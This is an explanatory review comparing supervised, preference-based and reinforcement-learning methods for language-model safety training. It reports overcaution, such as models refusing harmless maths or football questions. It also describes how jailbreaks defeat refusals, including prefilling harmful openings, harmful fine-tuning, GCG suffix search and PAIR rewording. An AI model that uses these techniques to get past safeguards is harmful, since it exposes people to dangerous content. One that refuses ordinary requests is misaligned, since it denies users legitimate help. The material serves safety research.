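# How deep safety training goes in language models: supervised, preference-based and reinforcement learning methods compared

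## What are the training methods, and what would make their safety deep?

In safety training, developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering the rest. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the network only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which is knowledgeable and fluent but has little tendency to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. The chat assistants built from these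 models gave harmful answers to 0% (Meta's Llama) and 2.1% (Google's Gemma).

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in three stages, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). First, they fine-tune the base model on good example answers. Second, they have the resulting model write pairs of answers, ask people which one is better, and train another network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Third, they use reinforcement learning to make the model write answers that the reward model scores highly. The paper proposes a shorter method that leaves out the reward model and trains directly on the pairs.

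Supervised, preference-based and reinforcement learning methods can each produce a model that refuses direct requests for something harmful. It is much less clear that the resulting models would behave alike when someone writes the start of the model's response, trains it further, or uses it for something the safety data didn't cover. Comparing them in those cases requires knowing what each method changes.

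### What each method does with one harmful prompt

For example, suppose a prompt $x$ asks for instructions on breaking into a house. The safe answer $y^+$ begins "I cannot", and the harmful answer $y^-$ begins "Sure".

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is imitation. Training raises the probability of each token of $y^+$ in turn, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+)\sim D}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta\left(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}\right)$$

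where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D$ for the dataset of prompts and safe answers, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over it, and $|y^+|$ for the answer's length in tokens. $\pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token number $t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. Every term in the sum has the earlier part of the *safe* answer behind it. The update makes "cannot" likelier after "I", and so on to the end. Since the probabilities at each position add up to one, a likelier "I" at the start also means a less likely "Sure". But nothing in the loss concerns what should follow "Sure" if that word turns up anyway. The harmful answer does not appear in the loss at all, and imitation can even lift answers of that kind. When Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred half of a dialogue dataset,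 the rejected answers became more likely along with the preferred ones.

Online reinforcement learning (RL) drops the fixed example. The model writes its own answers to $x$, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Rafailov and colleagues write the standard goal as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right]$$

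Here $D$ supplies only prompts, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the current model generates the answers (on-policy data). The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken right after SFT. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards odd answers on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

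Two algorithms do most of this work, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each token of each sampled answer, both maximise

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

and average the result over tokens and answers. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the answers, and $\rho_t$ is the factor by which a token's probability has changed since then. The clipping removes any gain from pushing that factor beyond $1\pm\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction, which discourages large jumps from one batch. $A_t$, the advantage, measures how much better than expected the token turned out to be.

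The two algorithms differ over what "expected" means. PPO trains another network, the value model, to estimate it. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, draws a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_{i} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In basic GRPO, every token of answer $i$ receives that one number. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, and its standard version puts the KL term in the loss, whereas PPO usually subtracts it from the reward. Some recent versions omit the KL term, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematics with tools. Readers therefore can't tell from the name "GRPO" alone whether anything held the model close to where it started.

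Suppose six of eight sampled answers to the house-breaking prompt are refusals, which score 1, and two are compliant answers, which score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every token of the refusals gets an advantage of about 0.58 and every token of the compliant answers about −1.73. This update directly lowers the probability of harmful text that the model itself produced, which SFT never does. Once all eight answers are refusals, every advantage is zero and the score provides no further training signal on this prompt.

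### DPO, and how its loss can fall while the safe answer fades

Preference optimisation keeps the RL goal and does away with the sampling. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), comes out of a piece of algebra. The exact solution of the RL objective is a model $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turned round, this gives the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\left(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The prompt-only term cancels in the subtraction, and fitting the remainder to recorded choices gives

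$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\delta_\theta(x,y^+)-\delta_\theta(x,y^-)\right]\right), \qquad \delta_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$D$ now holds triples of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and $\delta_\theta(x,y)$ is how far an answer's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model. The quantity inside $\sigma$, called the margin, is $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' movements. The loss depends only on the margin.

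A small calculation shows an awkward consequence of this. Changes in log-probability are measured in nats, and a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by $e$, about 2.72. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and both answers start with a probability of 10%, which is easy to follow but realistic only for very short answers. Before training, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
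| Safe answer, change in nats | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful answer, change in nats | −3 | −7 |
| Margin | 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 | 0.1 × (−2 + 7) = 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Safe answer's probability, from 10% | 74% | 1.4% |

Both runs reach the same loss, but in run B the safe answer has become seven times less likely. Almost 99% of the probability is on answers outside the pair, which the loss does not measure. Those answers could just as well be compliance in different words as other refusals.

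Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this happens in practice, and called it likelihood displacement. In one-word experiments, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". They then used DPO to teach refusal to two chat models that already refused most harmful prompts, with pairs of answers the models had written themselves. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the training made one refusal less likely in favour of a very similar one. Filtering out the pairs whose answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, as did adding an SFT term to the loss, though less effectively. Razin and colleagues do not claim that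 the effect is universal, and developers have used DPO successfully, but the experiment shows that a falling DPO loss cannot be taken as evidence that a model is becoming safer.

DPO has a milder version of the same weakness. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's push to make the safe answer more likely shrinks exponentially as that answer's lead over the harmful one grows, even if the safe answer is still improbable.

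ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, keeps an absolute pull on the safe answer. Hong and colleagues add a preference term to the SFT loss and train once, with no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

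$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the imitation loss on $y^+$, and $P_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the answer's probability per token (the geometric mean over its tokens, so that long answers are not penalized for their length). $\lambda$ weights the preference term and was set between 0.1 and 0.25 for the paper's larger models. For the house-breaking prompt, the update raises the refusal's probability and widens the gap between it and the harmful answer's. An outcome like run B would raise the SFT part of the loss.

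### Where principles and reasoning come in

Constitutional training and reasoning-based training are choices about what goes into the objectives above, not further items on the list. *DeepSeekMath* makes this easier to see by writing every method's update in terms of the same three ingredients: where the answers come from, what supplies the reward, and how the algorithm turns that reward into a push up or down on each answer's probability. SFT takes its answers from a fixed set and pushes them all up equally. GRPO samples answers from the current model and pushes each one up or down in proportion to its advantage.

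Developers can use a constitution, a document that states how a model should behave and why, at any of these points. They can use it to write example answers for SFT. They can give it to an AI labeller as a rubric for choosing between two answers, which produces pairs for DPO or for a reward model. They can also have a grader apply it to sampled answers during RL. Reasoning-based training changes the content of the answers so that the model works through the request before it replies. The best-known case is deliberative alignment, in which the model reasons over a written safety policy. Reasoning-based training can also be used with more than one objective. For example, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) combines safety reasoning with RL that uses automatically checkable rewards.

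Comparisons of SFT and RL usually change several ingredients at once. *DeepSeekMath* reports a cleaner test, though on mathematics. It compares fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers sampled before training with fine-tuning it on correct answers sampled afresh as training went on. The model trained on fresh answers did clearly better on two benchmarks, with the gap opening late in training. The algorithm was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the source of the data.

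### A few tokens deep

The idea that safety has a depth goes back to Qi and colleagues in 2024. They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to their harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". So they took base models, which had no safety training, and started their responses with "I cannot fulfill". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 5.4% for base Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 2.7% for base Gemma. Base models already continue a refusal once it has started, because text normally runs that way. Safety training could therefore earn nearly all of its test score by changing only the first few words of a response.

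The KL divergence between the base and chat versions of each model, measured at every token of the same harmful answers, was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards. Deep into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted much the same next token as the base model.

Prefilling turns that measurement into a behavioural test. The tester supplies the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In the conference version of the same paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ASR was 0% with no prefill, 42.1% with five tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty.

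Their explanation covers both imitation and RL. People who write example answers for SFT do not write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the scorer to penalize, as in the group of eight refusals above. Later theory is consistent with this explanation. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the training signal of both SFT and DPO shrinks at late positions, and *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) extends a similar argument to RL from human feedback.

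There are signs that the choice of method also matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) kept the DPO loss but introduced the training pairs in stages. Averaged over three models, the suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models also resisted prefilling better. *SAVeR$^2$* reports that its model's KL divergence from the starting model stays high throughout the answer on safety prompts and low on general ones. The KL result is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Qi and colleagues point out, KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, not whether the change made it safer.

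Even when a model's safety behaviour is shallow, its internal state may still indicate that it is writing something harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and read the model's internal state at those points. The longer the harmful answer had run, the more clearly that state indicated harm.

The original measurements come from seven-billion-parameter models in two families. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls shallowness a known property of current models, but cites the 2024 work as evidence. How far shallowness extends to the largest models of 2026 is less certain than the frequent repetition of the claim suggests.

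### Three tests of depth

Depth of safety is how much safe behaviour remains under prefilling, further fine-tuning and distribution shift. To test the effect of further fine-tuning, researchers train the model on new data and measure its safety again. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made this a standard test by removing the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Ordinary, well-meant datasets also reduced safety, but by less. Distribution shift means using the model on inputs or tasks unlike those in its safety training, such as an unfamiliar format or a long agentic task.

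A model can do well on one of these and badly on another because they interfere with different things. Prefilling changes the text that the model has to continue, but not the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights. Distribution shift leaves both intact, but the request may not resemble anything the model learned to refuse.

Safety training by Qi and colleagues produced a model whose safety looks deep on one test but not on others. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse 256 harmful prompts, half the time with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer already in place before the refusal, and mixed in ordinary prompts to preserve its usefulness. The attack success rate (ASR) after a five-token prefill, which this training imitated, fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The training helped less against two other attacks. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still brought ASR to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for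 the original model, and an attack that recasts requests as coding tasks still succeeded 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%.

Even there, the protection weakened for prefills longer than the harmful text in the training data. A variant trained with at most five harmful tokens had an attack success rate of 3.0% after a five-token prefill and 41.8% after a forty-token prefill.

A defence may also resist fine-tuning without resisting prefilling. The same researchers devised a fine-tuning loss that keeps the first five tokens close to the original chat model's, and with it, training on the 100 harmful examples raised ASR only to 4.6%. But there is no reason to expect this loss to improve behaviour once someone has prefilled past those tokens. It also protects a model only when whoever fine-tunes it has to use that loss, as on a company's own fine-tuning service.

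### Why attack success needs a second number

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so ASR means little without a measure of over-refusal, which researchers report as the refusal rate on harmless prompts.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied safety SFT to a version of Llama-3 whose refusals had been trained away. ASR on one set of harmful prompts fell from 85.71% to 1.36%, but the model went from refusing none of the school mathematics problems in a standard test to refusing 95.75% of them. This happened even though the training mix included some 22,000 ordinary prompts to prevent such refusals. Xue and colleagues conclude that the model learned to refuse in response to harmless wording, such as "Can you help me", that appears in both harmful and ordinary prompts. When they replaced the ordinary prompts with 248 harmless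 ones modelled on the harmful set, refusals of mathematics fell to 0.99% and ASR rose to 7.95%, so a comparison on ASR alone would favour the model that refuses nearly all the mathematics problems.

The two rates also depend on how replies are judged. Xue and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Under that rule, a harmless but evasive reply counts as a success, while one that apologises and then complies does not. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each reply was harmful. An attack success rate of 8% therefore means different things in the two studies, so comparisons between training methods are safest within a single study.

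## Which method holds up best when the starting model is the same?

Only a few studies have trained copies of the same starting model by different methods and tested them in the same way. In those studies, plain SFT usually does worst, and online RL ranks first or near first in every study that included it. The order of the preference methods changes from study to study, and no study varied only the method.

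### Imitation and reinforcement, with and without reasoning

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, come closest to a direct answer. They started from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model that did not reason before answering. They first taught it to reason with a light round of SFT on about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers, which the larger model DeepSeek-R1 had written for 1,000 harmful prompts. They then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 other prompts, and called the combined method TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety).

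The reward came from a moderation classifier that scored how harmful the answer was on harmful prompts, and from a general preference model that scored how helpful it was on harmless ones. Any response without properly marked reasoning scored zero. The harmless prompts mattered a great deal because, in early runs without them, the reward quickly reached its ceiling, the reasoning shrank, and the model refused even harmless requests, such as explaining how to shoot a goal in football. Half of the harmless prompts in the final recipe looked harmful, which further reduced needless refusals.

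For comparison, the researchers trained three other versions on the same prompts:

- **SFT with reasoning** copied eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt, to match the eight that GRPO samples.
- **DPO with reasoning** used pairs ranked by the TARS reward, with an SFT term added to the loss.
- **RL without reasoning** used the same reward and algorithm as TARS but left the reasoning out of both training stages.

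They trained each version on five mixtures of prompts, ranging from 10% to 90% harmful. This produced a curve of safety against compliance for each method, so if a model achieved safety by refusing everything, its low compliance would show. They measured safety by putting 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, through four kinds of attack, three of which they optimised separately against each model. They measured compliance using the harmless but suspicious-looking questions in XSTest.

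TARS gave the best balance across the mixtures. RL without reasoning also did better than SFT with reasoning. A larger share of harmful prompts made the RL models safer and more inclined to refuse, but had little effect on the SFT and DPO models. Kim and colleagues conclude that SFT overfits to its training prompts. The TARS model also compared well with 8-billion-parameter Llama models, including one with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal states that produce harmful text. It reasoned for longer when the right answer was less obvious, averaging 290 tokens on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice it was unqualified to give.

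### Why two attacks give opposite orders

Whether SFT with reasoning or RL without reasoning was safer depended on the attack, which the average over four attacks doesn't show. SFT with reasoning was safer under GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for a string of text that weakens its refusals. RL without reasoning was safer under PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request based on the target's answers. TARS did best under both attacks.

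The explanation is which part of the response each attack targets. GCG looks for a string that makes the model likely to start its output with a harmful opening, and a reasoning model's output starts with its reasoning. Targeting the answer instead would mean searching through what may be more than a thousand tokens of reasoning, which the researchers judged infeasible. Some attacked models therefore wrote a harmful answer where the reasoning should have been, closed the reasoning, and then wrote a second, safe answer. The evaluation counted only the text after the reasoning closed. A model without reasoning writes only one answer, so it can't follow a harmful answer with a safe one.

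PAIR targets the final answer without interfering with the reasoning, so the outcome depends on how well the model judges a reworded request. The reasoning that models had copied during SFT often failed at this. The figures below are for the models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The defence rate is the share of attacks that fail, or 100% minus ASR.

| | TARS | SFT with reasoning |
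|---|---|---|
| GCG: responses with the reasoning properly closed | 68.65% | 91.85% |
| GCG: defence rate for those responses | 92.79% | 82.73% |
| GCG: defence rate for the other responses | 83.82% | 78.90% |
| PAIR: responses with the reasoning properly closed | 99.89% | 94.79% |
| PAIR: defence rate for those responses | 94.45% | 72.97% |

GCG broke the format of almost a third of the TARS model's responses, so the 92.79% leaves out many of the cases where the attack had the most effect. Weighting responses with intact and broken formatting by their frequency gives a defence rate of about 90% for TARS and 82% for SFT. The gap under PAIR is more than twice as large, at 21 points, and broken formatting barely affects it. The PAIR result is therefore better evidence that RL improved the model's judgement. The GCG result for SFT partly reflects the grading rule, since anyone who could read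 the reasoning would still have seen the harmful text.

### Did SFT get a fair chance?

SFT did not reach a high defence rate even with better examples. The SFT model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses, which are not always safe. Kim and colleagues accepted this in the first stage of TARS because the later RL stage could correct it, but the SFT model had no such stage. To test whether flawed examples explained the SFT model's result, they sampled 16 responses per prompt and trained on the eight that scored highest on the TARS reward. SFT with twice as many passes through the data and a different set of harmful prompts also did not reach a high rate.

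The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, is a more serious concern. The SFT and DPO models trained at $3\times10^{-4}$, ten times the rate of the light SFT stage in TARS. In the researchers' own tests, a heavier first stage, at $1\times10^{-4}$ and with twice as many passes through the data, made the model's responses less varied and gave a worse result after RL. Their additional SFT runs used $1\times10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$, and they concluded that SFT's performance depended more on the learning rate than on the choice of examples or the amount of compute. They report no run of this second SFT stage at the light stage's rate, so better tuning might close some of the gap.

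The SFT model also learned from another model's responses, while the RL models learned from their own. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of the reward from the benefit of on-policy data. Fine-tuning the starting model on its own highest-scoring responses would have helped separate the two.

### What preference pairs add to imitation

Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct had already been through its developer's post-training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, avoided that complication by starting from three base models. They trained each one in three ways: with SFT, with SFT on answers preceded by reasoning that GPT-4o had written, and with ORPO. They mainly studied how refusal works inside the resulting models, but they also measured behaviour on 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, in varied disguises, and 420 from StrongREJECT, some direct and others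 in one of six standard disguises.

| Starting model | Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
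| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest ASR on both tests for all three models, with an especially large difference for Gemma. However, the training data also differed. Both SFT versions used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Because ORPO trains on pairs, Nguyen and colleagues went back to the source of the safety prompts and built a set of 11,179 safety examples, with no ordinary prompts. The ORPO models were therefore trained on almost three times as many safety examples as the SFT models. The difference in data alone could lower ASR, so Gemma's 3.4% can't be credited to the objective.

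The over-refusal figures are harder to attribute to the training data. A model trained only on safety prompts should refuse more harmless requests, but the ORPO models refused fewer than the plain SFT models in all three families. The difference was small for Gemma and large for the other two. This is some evidence that the preference pairs taught the models to distinguish harmful from harmless requests better than imitation did.

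Some of ORPO's low ASR may also reflect lost ability. On 200 four-choice knowledge questions, where guessing would score about 25%, the Llama model scored 28.5% after ORPO and 35.5% after SFT. A model that scores this close to chance may produce less harmful text because it produces less useful text of any kind. Gemma also lost ability but stayed well above chance.

The two SFT versions allow a cleaner comparison because they share the same prompts. Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three families and cut ASR on StrongREJECT, most for Llama and Gemma. On WildJailbreak it changed ASR by less than six points, and Qwen's ASR rose slightly. In one published example of a disguised request, the Llama model was asked for coded social media posts insinuating that a public figure had joined the crowd of January 6. Its reasoning classified the task as creative and persuasive writing and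 therefore safe, and it wrote the posts.

### Preference pairs against online RL

Nguyen and colleagues left out online RL. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, compared it with DPO, starting from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that someone else had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests readily. They first used 500 SFT examples to teach the model to write a draft, criticise it and revise it. Then they ran 100 steps of GRPO on 1,600 harmful prompts. A judge model assessed each draft and revision against a list of 167 questions, which produced scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The basic reward was

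$$r = \min\left(s_{\text{harmless}},\; \frac{s_{\text{helpful}} + s_{\text{honest}} + s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\right)$$

so that a very helpful answer could not make up for a harmful one. A large bonus rewarded revisions that improved on the draft.

For DPO, the researchers used the same 1,600 prompts. The preferred answers came from Meta's safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the rejected ones came from the uncensored starting model. They trained one version for 100 steps and another for 800.

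| | GRPO, 100 steps | DPO, 100 steps | DPO, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on six sets of harmful requests, equally weighted | 26% | 61% | 35% |
| ASR on seven HarmBench attacks | 51.8% | 67.3% | 43.0% |
| Refusals of 200 harmless requests | 0.67% | 4.8% | 6.5% |

GRPO clearly did better than DPO with the same number of steps. Against the longer DPO run, the result depends on the test. When Dineen and colleagues pool the prompts from the six sets, the two are almost equal (18.7% for GRPO and 18.4% for DPO), but nine-tenths of those prompts come from one set. On HarmBench, the longer DPO run was safer under six of the seven attacks. GRPO was much safer under the seventh, AutoDAN, which evolves disguises for a request.

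The number of steps is a poor measure of how much training each model received. The 800-step run used batches of four prompts and the 100-step runs used batches of 16, so eight times the steps meant only twice the examples. But each GRPO step sampled 80 responses, each with a draft and a revision for the judge to assess. The GRPO model also had the extra SFT stage. That stage alone did little for safety, as the model still gave harmful answers to 80.6% of the requests in one set, but it taught the draft-and-revise format. The evaluation scored only the revision, and the researchers acknowledge that harmful drafts persisted after training. The RL model therefore had a second attempt that its competitor lacked, as TARS did under GCG.

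Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in the EACL workshop paper *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared RL with preference methods without giving any model a second attempt. They started from LLaMA-7B after SFT on ordinary instructions, then trained it with PPO, DPO, ORPO or KTO on a mixture of ordinary and safety data. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) resembles DPO but needs only a good or bad label for each answer, rather than pairs of answers. The researchers asked each model harmful questions, without jailbreaks, from the dataset that had supplied the safety training data and from two others, and counted how often it gave a harmful answer.

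| | PKU-SafeRLHF (used in training) | BeaverTails (new) | DataAdvisor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on ordinary instructions only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

The four methods perform fairly similarly on familiar data but very differently on new data, so a test on familiar data alone would have missed most of the difference between ORPO and PPO. Every method needlessly refused about 2% of requests or fewer, but the test used ordinary instructions, which are much less likely than XSTest questions to provoke a refusal.

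The SFT row shows the starting model, which had seen no safety data, so the results can't show how SFT on safe answers would have compared. In a further test, Janiak and colleagues took 16 answers from the SFT model for each question and kept the one that PPO's reward model scored highest. Even with more varied sampling than in the table, the chosen answers were harmful for 73.9% of the DataAdvisor questions, compared with 2.0% for PPO. PPO training with that reward model evidently led the model to give safe answers that it had rarely produced before.

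The preference methods ranked differently on a second model, Qwen2, which the researchers did not train with PPO. Qwen2 gave harmful answers to 16.9% and 15.8% of the questions in the two new datasets after KTO training, and to 42.4% and 42.1% after DPO training.

### Why DPO can fail under prefilling

None of these four comparisons tested prefilling. The shrinking push that Zhao and colleagues found in DPO gives a reason to expect trouble there. In the notation used earlier, one DPO update moves the model's weights in the direction

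$$\beta\, w\,\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right], \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where $m$ is the margin. The same factor $w$, which starts at 0.5, scales both pushes, so it weakens the pull towards the safe answer even when the margin has grown only because the harmful answer became less likely.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the harmful answer is 100 tokens long. If the answer's log-probability falls by half a nat per token, or 50 nats in total, while the refusal's stays the same, the margin reaches 5 and $w$ drops to 0.007. The model then learns almost nothing more from this pair, even though the refusal has become no more likely.

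The fall of 50 nats need not be spread over the whole answer either. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so DPO can produce much of the fall by making the first few tokens extremely unlikely. Prefilling supplies those tokens, so the outcome then depends on whether the model breaks off and refuses. Ordinary DPO pairs teach that no more than ordinary SFT examples do.

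Zhao and colleagues therefore split the objective in two. The first part is SFT on refusals that begin after a random number of tokens from a harmful answer. Its push towards refusal does not shrink as the margin grows. The second part lowers the probability of harmful answers. The researchers report substantially lower attack success on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, particularly under prefilling and attacks that append text to the request. The method changes the data as well as the loss, much like Qi and colleagues' training on interrupted harmful answers.

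### Where the rankings conflict

The evidence that online RL beats imitation is stronger than the evidence that it beats preference optimisation. In the TARS experiments, RL without reasoning had a better overall balance than SFT with reasoning, although it did worse under GCG. RL's clearest leads over preference methods come from TARS and *QA-LIGN*, where the DPO training is open to question or the RL model could revise its answer. In the EACL comparison, PPO had neither advantage and performed about as well as DPO, even though the researchers had tuned PPO's KL penalty to limit false refusals.

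ORPO's results appear to conflict more than any other method's, but the two rankings of safety training could both be right because they compare it with different methods. Nguyen and colleagues found that ORPO did better than SFT, while Janiak and colleagues found that it did worse than PPO, DPO and KTO on LLaMA-7B. An order with SFT at the bottom, ORPO above it and the other three higher still would fit both results. ORPO also had the lowest ASR after long fine-tuning on school mathematics in *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), though that result measures how well existing safety survives.

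It is less clear whether ORPO's SFT term helps or hurts. Janiak and colleagues suspect that it causes the poor results on new data, whereas the analysis of DPO suggests that refusal training needs a steady pull towards the safe answer. Both could be right if that pull makes the model refuse reliably on the training prompts but makes its refusals depend closely on how those prompts are worded.

The disagreement over DPO is harder to explain. It was among the safest methods on LLaMA-7B, yet it had little effect on safety in the TARS experiments. The shrinking push can't fully explain this, because Kim and colleagues had added an SFT term to their DPO loss. Their tests were harder, with optimised attacks instead of plain questions. They also trained DPO at 300 times the learning rate that Janiak and colleagues used, on a different and much smaller model. In *QA-LIGN*, smaller batches and twice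 the data moved DPO from well behind GRPO on HarmBench to ahead of it, so a low rank for DPO may reflect how researchers ran it more than the objective itself.

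## Does safety learned by reinforcement reach further than imitated refusals?

Studies have found mixed results on whether safety training generalises better with RL than with SFT. Many researchers would have expected online RL to beat plain SFT in the comparisons above, because of a broader claim that RL generalises while SFT memorises. If that claim holds for safety, a model trained by RL should keep refusing harmful requests when their topic or disguise is new to it. The claim comes from experiments on summaries, a card game and street navigation, and fewer studies have tested it on safety.

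### Where the claim comes from

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT with RL from human feedback (RLHF). They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then trained it further with PPO, using a reward model built from about 64,000 human comparisons. To test whether the skill carried over, they had both models summarise news articles, and GPT-4 compared each summary with a reference. They ran similar tests on models that other researchers had trained to follow instructions.

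The RLHF models did better on both familiar and new inputs, particularly new inputs very unlike the training data. Their answers to any one prompt were also much less varied. However, each RLHF model had been through SFT first and had then learned from extra human judgements. The result therefore shows that adding RL to SFT helps, but not that RL beats SFT when both have the same information.

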